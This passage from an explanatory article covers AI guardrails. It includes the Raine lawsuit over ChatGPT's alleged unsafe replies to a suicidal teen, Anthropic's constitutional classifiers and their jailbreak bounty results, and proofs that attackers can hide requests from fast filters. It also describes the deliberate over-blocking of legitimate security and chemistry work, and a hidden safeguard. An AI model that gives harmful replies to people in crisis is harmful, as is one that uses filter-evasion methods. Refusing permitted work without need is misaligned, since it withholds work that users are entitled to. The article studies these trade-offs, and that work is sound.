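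OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of use, which forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, and that his "misuse" contributed to the harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called this disturbing because Raine had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the rest supplies needed context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

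Both sides' counts could be accurate. ChatGPT could have referred him to a helpline a hundred times and still given unsafe replies, and the 377 flags are not evidence that ending the conversations would have saved him. The argument from the terms of use seems weaker as a defence of the product's design. If OpenAI's rules forbade these conversations and its software could recognise them, OpenAI still has to explain why ChatGPT continued them.

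### A flag that triggers nothing

A detector becomes part of a guardrail only when a rule connects its score to an action, such as blocking a reply, showing a helpline number, switching to another model or calling in a person. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had detector scores in Raine's case but no effective rule for acting on them.

By the complaint's figures, a rule that acted only above 90% confidence would have triggered 23 times in about seven months, compared with 181 times for a rule set at 50%. A rule could also add up weaker signals, so that twenty doubtful flags in a week counted for more than one. Edelson and colleagues say OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations in this way.

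They also cite OpenAI's documentation as claiming up to 99.8% accuracy at detecting self-harm content. That figure is less meaningful than it appears because OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time. The detector could also miss obvious danger. The complaint alleges that it scored the last photograph Raine uploaded, hours before his death, at 0% for self-harm.

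OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family sued, says that classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors. OpenAI admits that some replies got through because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The classifiers check the model's replies, but the family's main complaint is about warning signs that built up over months in the user's messages. A service needs to watch both, because a reply that is harmless in general may be dangerous for the person receiving it, as happened with Tessa's diet advice.

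### Why long conversations are harder

In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

The weights, and so the effects of training, stay the same throughout a conversation, but the input changes. The model computes each reply from the conversation so far, and after hundreds of messages that text contains much of one person's outlook and many of the model's own sympathetic replies. A likely explanation is that this text makes similar replies more likely, while most safety training used much shorter examples. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with false facts, which models accepted far more often within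 25 turns than within five.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the training worked equally well throughout. Suppose each reply to a person in crisis has a 99.9% chance of being safe. The chance of at least one failure is about 0.5% over five replies and 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, over 300. By April, Raine was using ChatGPT for more than 300 chats a day, according to the complaint.

Starting a new chat creates the opposite problem, because the model may no longer take an earlier warning sign into account. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was researching ways to keep its response consistent across separate conversations. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", which carry warning signs forward within a long conversation or into a later one. In its internal tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This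 suggests the summaries do little to worsen ordinary chats, but these tests did not measure how much they help people at risk.

### OpenAI's estimates of how many users are affected

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how often these conversations happen. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the method. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used them to measure real traffic. It also tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 model and older models.

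| | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in poor replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
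| Automated test score, October GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one column.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* cites a calculation by the broadcaster NPR that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is more than 1.35 million people. The calculation applies the October 2025 rate to a later user count, so it is only a rough estimate. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts, and with this many users, some will mention them to ChatGPT.

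OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because small errors matter when measuring something rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published rate for suicidal planning, unless OpenAI corrected for them. The company acknowledged that its detector produces false positives but gave no error rates.

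The improvement is probably real, though the most dramatic scores exaggerate it. OpenAI built its difficult tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model will tend to look better than the old ones on them. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card includes two self-harm tests that already existed when the August model launched, and the gains there are smaller. Unsafe replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on prompts about the intention to self-harm, and from 19.5% to 11% on requests for instructions. These rates come from hard cases and are much higher than the rates in ordinary use.

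The clinicians' ratings are more persuasive than the automated scores, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that experts differ on what a good reply is. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of long, challenging conversations, but did not say whether this was a percentage of replies or of whole conversations. The difference is large when a conversation can run to hundreds of replies.

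### Routing, alerts and age prediction

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing its most direct repair, a router that detects sensitive messages and can pass them to a different model in the middle of a chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. OpenAI had planned to use its slower reasoning models, which it says follow safety guidelines more consistently. But by October it was sending many of these messages to the updated GPT-5 Instant so that users would get a helpful reply sooner.

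Turley was responding to strong reactions from people who had chosen GPT-4o and noticed that another model was answering. Their annoyance is understandable, since a person who has just confided in one model may find a sudden change of tone cold. But a router can act on an uncertain signal without ending the conversation or alerting anyone else.

Parental controls followed the same month. They let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects possible distress. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts.

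These controls depend on families setting them up. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which is meant to cover teenagers whose parents haven't done so and those who gave a false date of birth. The software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the hours when it is used and how long it has existed. In doubtful cases ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, and an adult given them by mistake can verify their age to remove them. Children whom the software misclassifies as adults get the adult settings.

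Age prediction would not obviously have helped Raine, because the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had already stored his age. A later suit raises the same difficulty over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced these protections. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation, still unproven, that ChatGPT had his age and alerted nobody when he brought up ending his life 23 days before his death. The new alerts were supposed to prevent this kind of failure, but they reach only parents who have linked their accounts to their child's, so much may depend on whether the family had done that.

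There is little outside evidence on the new protections. Fortune (2025) described a study of how chatbots answered questions about suicide, published on the day the Raines sued. The study came too early to test the changes, and it covered only single-turn conversations. All the improvement figures above come from OpenAI. A convincing independent test would use accounts set up as a teenager's to run long simulated conversations over several days and chats, and would record whether an alert arrived and how quickly.

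### Privacy, and the fear of abandoning people

People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of these conversations. But a small team reviewed threats to others and could refer imminent ones to the police.

The base-rate problem strengthens the privacy objection. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about one in eight alerts would be correct. If each alert sent police to someone's door, most visits would be mistakes, and some would be dangerous. Alerting a parent can also do harm if the parent is causing the child's distress.

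Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who worked on the study that Fortune described, pointed out that society already lets clinicians temporarily restrict a patient's liberty to prevent a suicide. But a classifier has only text to work from, without a clinician's direct contact with the patient or accountability for the decision.

A sensible service would intrude more only as it becomes more confident that a user is in distress. A weak signal could trigger a more careful model, which would barely affect the user if the signal is wrong. A strong or repeated signal could bring in a human reviewer, and only the reviewer could decide to call a parent or an emergency service. Human review still means that a stranger reads the conversation, so users should know about it in advance. The privacy objection is much weaker against withholding dangerous instructions, because that doesn't require telling anyone.

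The other objection is that a chatbot that refuses to talk may leave a person alone when they most need help. Mehrotra complained that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by only suggesting a hotline. A blunt refusal could also teach people to hide what they mean. On this view, OpenAI's move from refusal to supportive conversation was reasonable, whatever its motive.

The Raines' complaint shows the opposite risk, that a system told never to end a conversation may become a person's only confidant. But refusing to help with self-harm and refusing to talk are separate decisions. A model can withhold information about methods every time, however long the conversation, and still answer kindly, ask whether the person is safe now, and help them write to a friend. ChatGPT refers American users to the 988 crisis line and British users to Samaritans, and OpenAI has planned one-click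 access to emergency services. Ending the chat automatically, as the family asks, seems safest when the user is handed over to a person who is available, since otherwise it might protect the operator better than the user.

### The lawsuits up to December 2026

American courts have so far mostly decided where and how these cases will proceed. In early 2026 California coordinated a group of them, including *Raine*, in San Francisco. The court found common questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve cases in the original order. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the total could reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation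 could last for years. As of early December 2026, *Raine* appears to have no settlement, trial date or ruling on the merits.

Two rulings in April 2026 went against OpenAI on narrower points. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. A federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside a separate state case over his mother's death, because the two raise different questions about causation (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep another man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, though her lawyer said the company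 had refused to act for months.

The larger legal questions remain open. Section 230, an American law, has long shielded websites from liability for what other people post on them. Plaintiffs argue that it doesn't protect a company's own design choices, such as persistent memory or a humanlike manner. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how, in May 2025, a Florida court let such claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, without deciding whether a chatbot is a "product". Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others brought by families, so the court never ruled on the merits.

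Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also allege that sycophancy builds dependence. Misleading marketing may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide.

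### What California requires of companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, but many people use it as a companion, so the law arguably covers it.

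An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish that protocol. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

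The law requires some action once a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but it leaves most of the design to the operator. It sets no test for long conversations and doesn't require an alert to parents. If OpenAI's account of *Raine* is correct, ChatGPT had already made the required kind of referral more than 100 times. The duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, so age prediction matters legally as well as practically. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. This will give outsiders a regular count of referrals but won't show what the chatbot wrote after making them.

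## An experiment in filtering: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

In the Raine family's account, OpenAI's self-harm detector produced scores that led to no action. Anthropic designed its constitutional classifiers to block a request or stop an answer partway through when a score passes a threshold. They cover a much narrower danger, detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published how often the classifiers fail, how often they block ordinary users and how much computing they need. Few operators publish such figures for their guardrails.

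Anthropic is mainly concerned about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. One leaked answer is less worrying, because someone without scientific training would need help with many steps to make such a weapon and couldn't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### How Anthropic builds the classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first version, which they built in four steps:

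1. They write a "constitution", a list in plain language of forbidden and allowed content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry. It even lists counterfeiting money as harmless, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons.
2. A helpful-only model, which complies without refusing, writes requests and answers for every category. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying the styles of known jailbreaks. The team adds harmless text collected from contractors.
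3. They train two language models on the examples. The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads the answer.
4. They try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that catches the most attacks without exceeding a limit on wrong blocks. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a set of real multi-turn conversations.

Adding examples made from the allowed half of the list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned more precisely where the boundary between allowed and forbidden content lay.

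The output classifier's task is harder because it checks unfinished text. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If its estimates over four sentences are 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.64, and the threshold is 0.5, the service stops the answer during the fourth sentence and the user keeps the first three.

To train the output classifier, the team labels each whole answer as harmful or harmless and compares the classifier's estimate at every token with that label. If the estimate is p, the penalty is −log(p) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Training reduces the sum of these penalties. Later in training, the team gradually replaces p with the highest estimate so far in the answer, because in real use a single high estimate stops the answer.

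Stopping an answer partway helps only if the harmful part hasn't already appeared. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and found that the classifier had stopped 1.17% of them too late.

### From a prototype to a usable filter

For the first large test, Anthropic guarded its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with prototype classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a helpful-only model and passed any that had at least half as much detail.

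None of the testers' 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this partly on hours that the testers reported themselves, which may be too high. One report at first seemed to succeed completely because of a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer and would have done so even with a perfect classifier.

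However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so its resistance to attack was weak evidence of what a usable filter could do. For the next version, the team expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

| | Prototype | Version fit for production |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
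| Test | About 4,700 hours of human attacks | Thousands of machine-made attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computing | High | 23.7% |

The 86% is the success rate against Claude with its safety training but no classifiers. The team had filtered out attacks that failed even against a helpful-only model, so the rate is for strong attacks rather than typical ones.

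The added refusals, 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, amount to only 19. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research, reports that the rise was not statistically significant. Chemistry questions were blocked more often than the average. Claude itself refused 3.6% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions. A research chemist would run into this filter far more often than someone asking for a recipe. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes but cost more to run.

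In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four of the 339 participants who had passed the first question did so, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

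It is hard to tell whether a real attacker would need more time or less. Participants in the demo could see from its grader when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker couldn't, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week. But the classifiers in Anthropic's products were smaller than those in the demo and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

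### Cutting the cost with two stages

Further tests showed that some attacks succeeded against the first design because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request. Testers found serious failures about half as often, but the filter needed 50% more computing power.

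Most of that computation went to checking messages unrelated to weapons. The team therefore added a simpler check that runs before the thorough one. If the simple check uses c₁ units of computation per message, the thorough check uses c₂, and the simple check sends a share f of messages to the thorough one, the average computation per message is c₁ + f × c₂. In the first version of this design, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation needed to give every message the thorough check.

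The first check, which takes little compute, can flag many harmless messages without annoying anyone, because a flag only sends the message to a more thorough classifier. But it has to miss very few harmful exchanges, since the second classifier runs only on what the first one flags.

The lighter check accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so the team replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a harm score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier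 with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Because c₁ is close to zero, the average compute is about 0.055c₂, roughly an eighth of what the first two-stage version used.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the probe's training. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer. They also weighted each token's penalty in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score, so that the tokens that look most harmful count most and the harmless opening of a harmful answer counts very little. Under the 2025 method, a classifier was penalized for rating such an opening as harmless.

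For messages that the probe passes on to the careful classifier, the final score is a weighted average of 55% the probe's score and 45% the classifier's. The two work better together than either alone, and better than two ordinary classifiers, because their mistakes overlap less. Only an operator with access to the model's activations can use a probe, so a shop that rents its model over the internet would normally have to rely on the supplier for this protection.

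The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing (first design = 100) | Serious failures found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
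| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the classifiers need less compute. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

In the table, which compares all four designs on the same measure, the final design's refusal rate is only about a third lower than the first's, and it is higher than that of either intermediate design. Anthropic's larger figure, a fall of 87%, compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the filter scored in the background. It includes any requests that the filter was right to refuse, but harmful requests are so rare that many of the refusals were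 probably mistakes.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. At the first design's failure rate, they would have expected about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they weren't, and the designs guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

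### Can any outside filter be enough?

Amer and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, concerns rules that no algorithm can decide. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) objected instead, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, that a filter may have too little time. Operators want filters that run much faster than the model, and this difference in computing power can let an attacker hide a request from the filter.

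Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a long, fixed amount of computing to solve. For example, suppose the puzzle is to start with 2 and square it six times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut by dividing 2⁶ = 64 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computing 2⁴ = 16. With a number hundreds of digits long and a vast number of squarings, the person who chose the factors can still use the shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

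Given any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, Ball and colleagues construct an attacker and a model. The attacker's prompts look like those from the source but contain a message locked by a puzzle, and the model solves the puzzle and obeys the message. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the attacker's prompts from harmless ones. A filter that accepts nearly all the harmless prompts must therefore accept nearly all of the attacker's too.

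The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and this is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. (Two further theorems cover slower filters, but in those the attacker uses a key belonging to the model or shares a secret with it.)

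The theorem shows that some models have no adequate fast prompt filter, but it doesn't show this for every model, or for Claude in particular. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct is contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them. They give the example of a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. This is a fair reason not to call a filter unbreakable, but it provides no estimate of how often a present-day filter will fail.

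The main theorem also covers only filters on prompts. A filter on answers might still detect a dangerous answer even when the attacker has disguised the request well. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for answers, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise from the text, such as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a weapon are much closer to this easy case than the business plan, although disguised instructions may not be.

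They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe has some of that access, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. This doesn't prove the probe is secure, but the 2026 design did move in the direction the theory supports.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for such a limit experimentally in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They fitted several models with filters that had a limited budget, then gave them hostile prompts. The simplest filter sampled several candidate answers and released the one with the lowest risk score. The table shows the share of released answers that counted as harmful.

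| Model | 1 candidate | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a "harm floor" and found the same pattern with more elaborate filters. But both the risk scores and the harm labels came from simple rules based largely on keywords. If each answer from the smallest model had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 candidates would be harmful only about one time in a million. So either some prompts produced harmful answers almost every time, or the filter often chose a harmful answer when a safe one was available. The second would be a fault in the scoring, which a trained classifier might avoid. The rates were also still falling slightly at 64 candidates. The experiment is good evidence that giving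 a weak filter more candidates to choose from doesn't make it a strong one, but it doesn't measure the limits of classifiers like Anthropic's.

### What an imperfect filter can still do

The usual reply to these objections is that an imperfect filter can still be useful if it makes attacks slower, harder and easier to notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40 times between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Several hours would deter a curious amateur more than a determined group.

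A filter can also make a successful attack less useful. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a chain of steps that must all work. They assumed that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They based the attacker's access on their best tester, with full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from about 60% without the filter to about 7% with it. The model's main weakness is that it allows no second attempts, while a real attacker could ask again after a step failed.

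Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. They warn that attackers may find methods that reduce capability less.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic treats the real-time classifiers as one layer among several. Slower and stronger classifiers review exchanges afterwards, when no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks. Customers with a legitimate need for blocked material can apply for an exemption, and staff vet each applicant. The exemptions partly address the complaint about wrong blocks, though they help an established laboratory more than a student.

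When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write variations on it and retrain the classifier to block them. In a test on past attacks, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of hard biology questions, up from 17.9%, so repeated retraining could gradually make the filter less usable unless the team also added harmless examples.

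These outer layers matter because some attacks will get past the filter. In February 2026 AISI reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers but had set off many flags along the way. This suggests that operators should also monitor patterns across many requests.

Anthropic expected in 2025 that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. Such limited availability would seriously hinder an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, which Anthropic considers the most likely kind, but would hinder someone who could get everything they needed in one afternoon much less. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker in the second case and that it can't be confident how likely that case is.

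## One model released twice: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers that kept it from most work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those classifiers switched off, went to a small group of vetted organisations. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both. They also cost the same per token.

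Anthropic already ran classifiers on its recent models to prevent help with weapons, but they covered a narrow set of requests. The new model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted much broader classifiers. In April, it had given an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

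### Same weights, different results

Guarded and unguarded models usually differ in more than their guardrails, which makes the effect of the guardrails hard to isolate. Galactica and ChatGPT, for example, also differed in their training, purpose and audience. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so when they score differently on the same test, the difference must come from the checks around the model.

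The system card reports such a difference in cybersecurity. On tests such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Fable 5, the public version, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the work to that model. Where the classifiers didn't trigger, Fable and Mythos had broadly similar scores.

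Mythos is not an unguarded model, though. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could buy the model with every safeguard off. The launch plan had three forms:

| Form | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | Anyone |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Off | On | Vetted defenders of software |
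| Version for biologists, planned for later | On | Off | A few selected researchers |

All three forms went through the same safety training, so comparing their test results shows only the effect of the classifiers. This comparison doesn't extend to misuse rates in actual use, because Glasswing partners and the public have different aims. A low rate of misuse among the partners wouldn't show that it was safe to give Mythos to everyone.

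### Four kinds of request and a safety margin

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. In a post after the launch, Anthropic described four categories that it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of a power or water system | Block |
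| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

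The high-risk category includes much of a security professional's routine work. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that processes only the conversation can't confirm that a client signed a contract allowing someone to break into its systems, just as the filters in the financial tests couldn't determine whether the speaker was a broker or a cousin.

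In the low-risk category, Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that it believes are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Simple arithmetic shows why an operator might choose this. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, c the harm done by blocking a harmless request, and h the harm done by letting a harmful one through. Blocking is the better choice when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(c + h). If letting a harmful request through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the service should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 of every 1,000 requests blocked near that threshold are harmless.

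The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift the classifier's boundary only slightly, so the requests they let through come from the margin and would do little damage. The weakness of the scheme is that Anthropic chooses the values of c and h, and the legitimate users who bear c have no say in how much it counts.

### Fallback, and what "under 5%" counts

When one of Fable's new classifiers triggers in the Claude apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice of the switch. Developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

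Fallback reduces the harm of a wrong block, since the user still gets an answer. In the formula above, if a decent answer from a weaker model cuts c to a fifth, the sensible threshold drops from 0.1% to 0.02%. An operator with a good fallback can therefore use a wider safety margin, and is probably under less pressure to narrow it.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the trigger rate was less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure depends on what counts as a session. A session might be one question about a recipe or a whole day of programming, and one fallback during that day would count the same as twenty. The rate also varies widely between users, because at launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries.

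The 0.05% figure for Claude's classifiers measures something different, the share of an older model's traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' weapons classifiers would have refused. A rate can also differ a hundredfold depending on whether it is measured by session or by traffic. If a filter blocked 0.05% of requests at random, and each session had 100 requests, about 4.9% of sessions (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰) would have at least one block.

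Users noticed the wide margin at once. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive, with examples already spreading online, but described Anthropic's use of them as consistent and within its rights. The software engineer Addy Osmani called Fable the best tool he had for some hard problems, but called its guardrails "real friction". Both criticisms are mild, perhaps because users could see when the guardrails affected them.

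### The safeguard that users could not see

The 319-page system card also described a hidden safeguard that applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage the day after the launch, and it caused an outcry among AI researchers.

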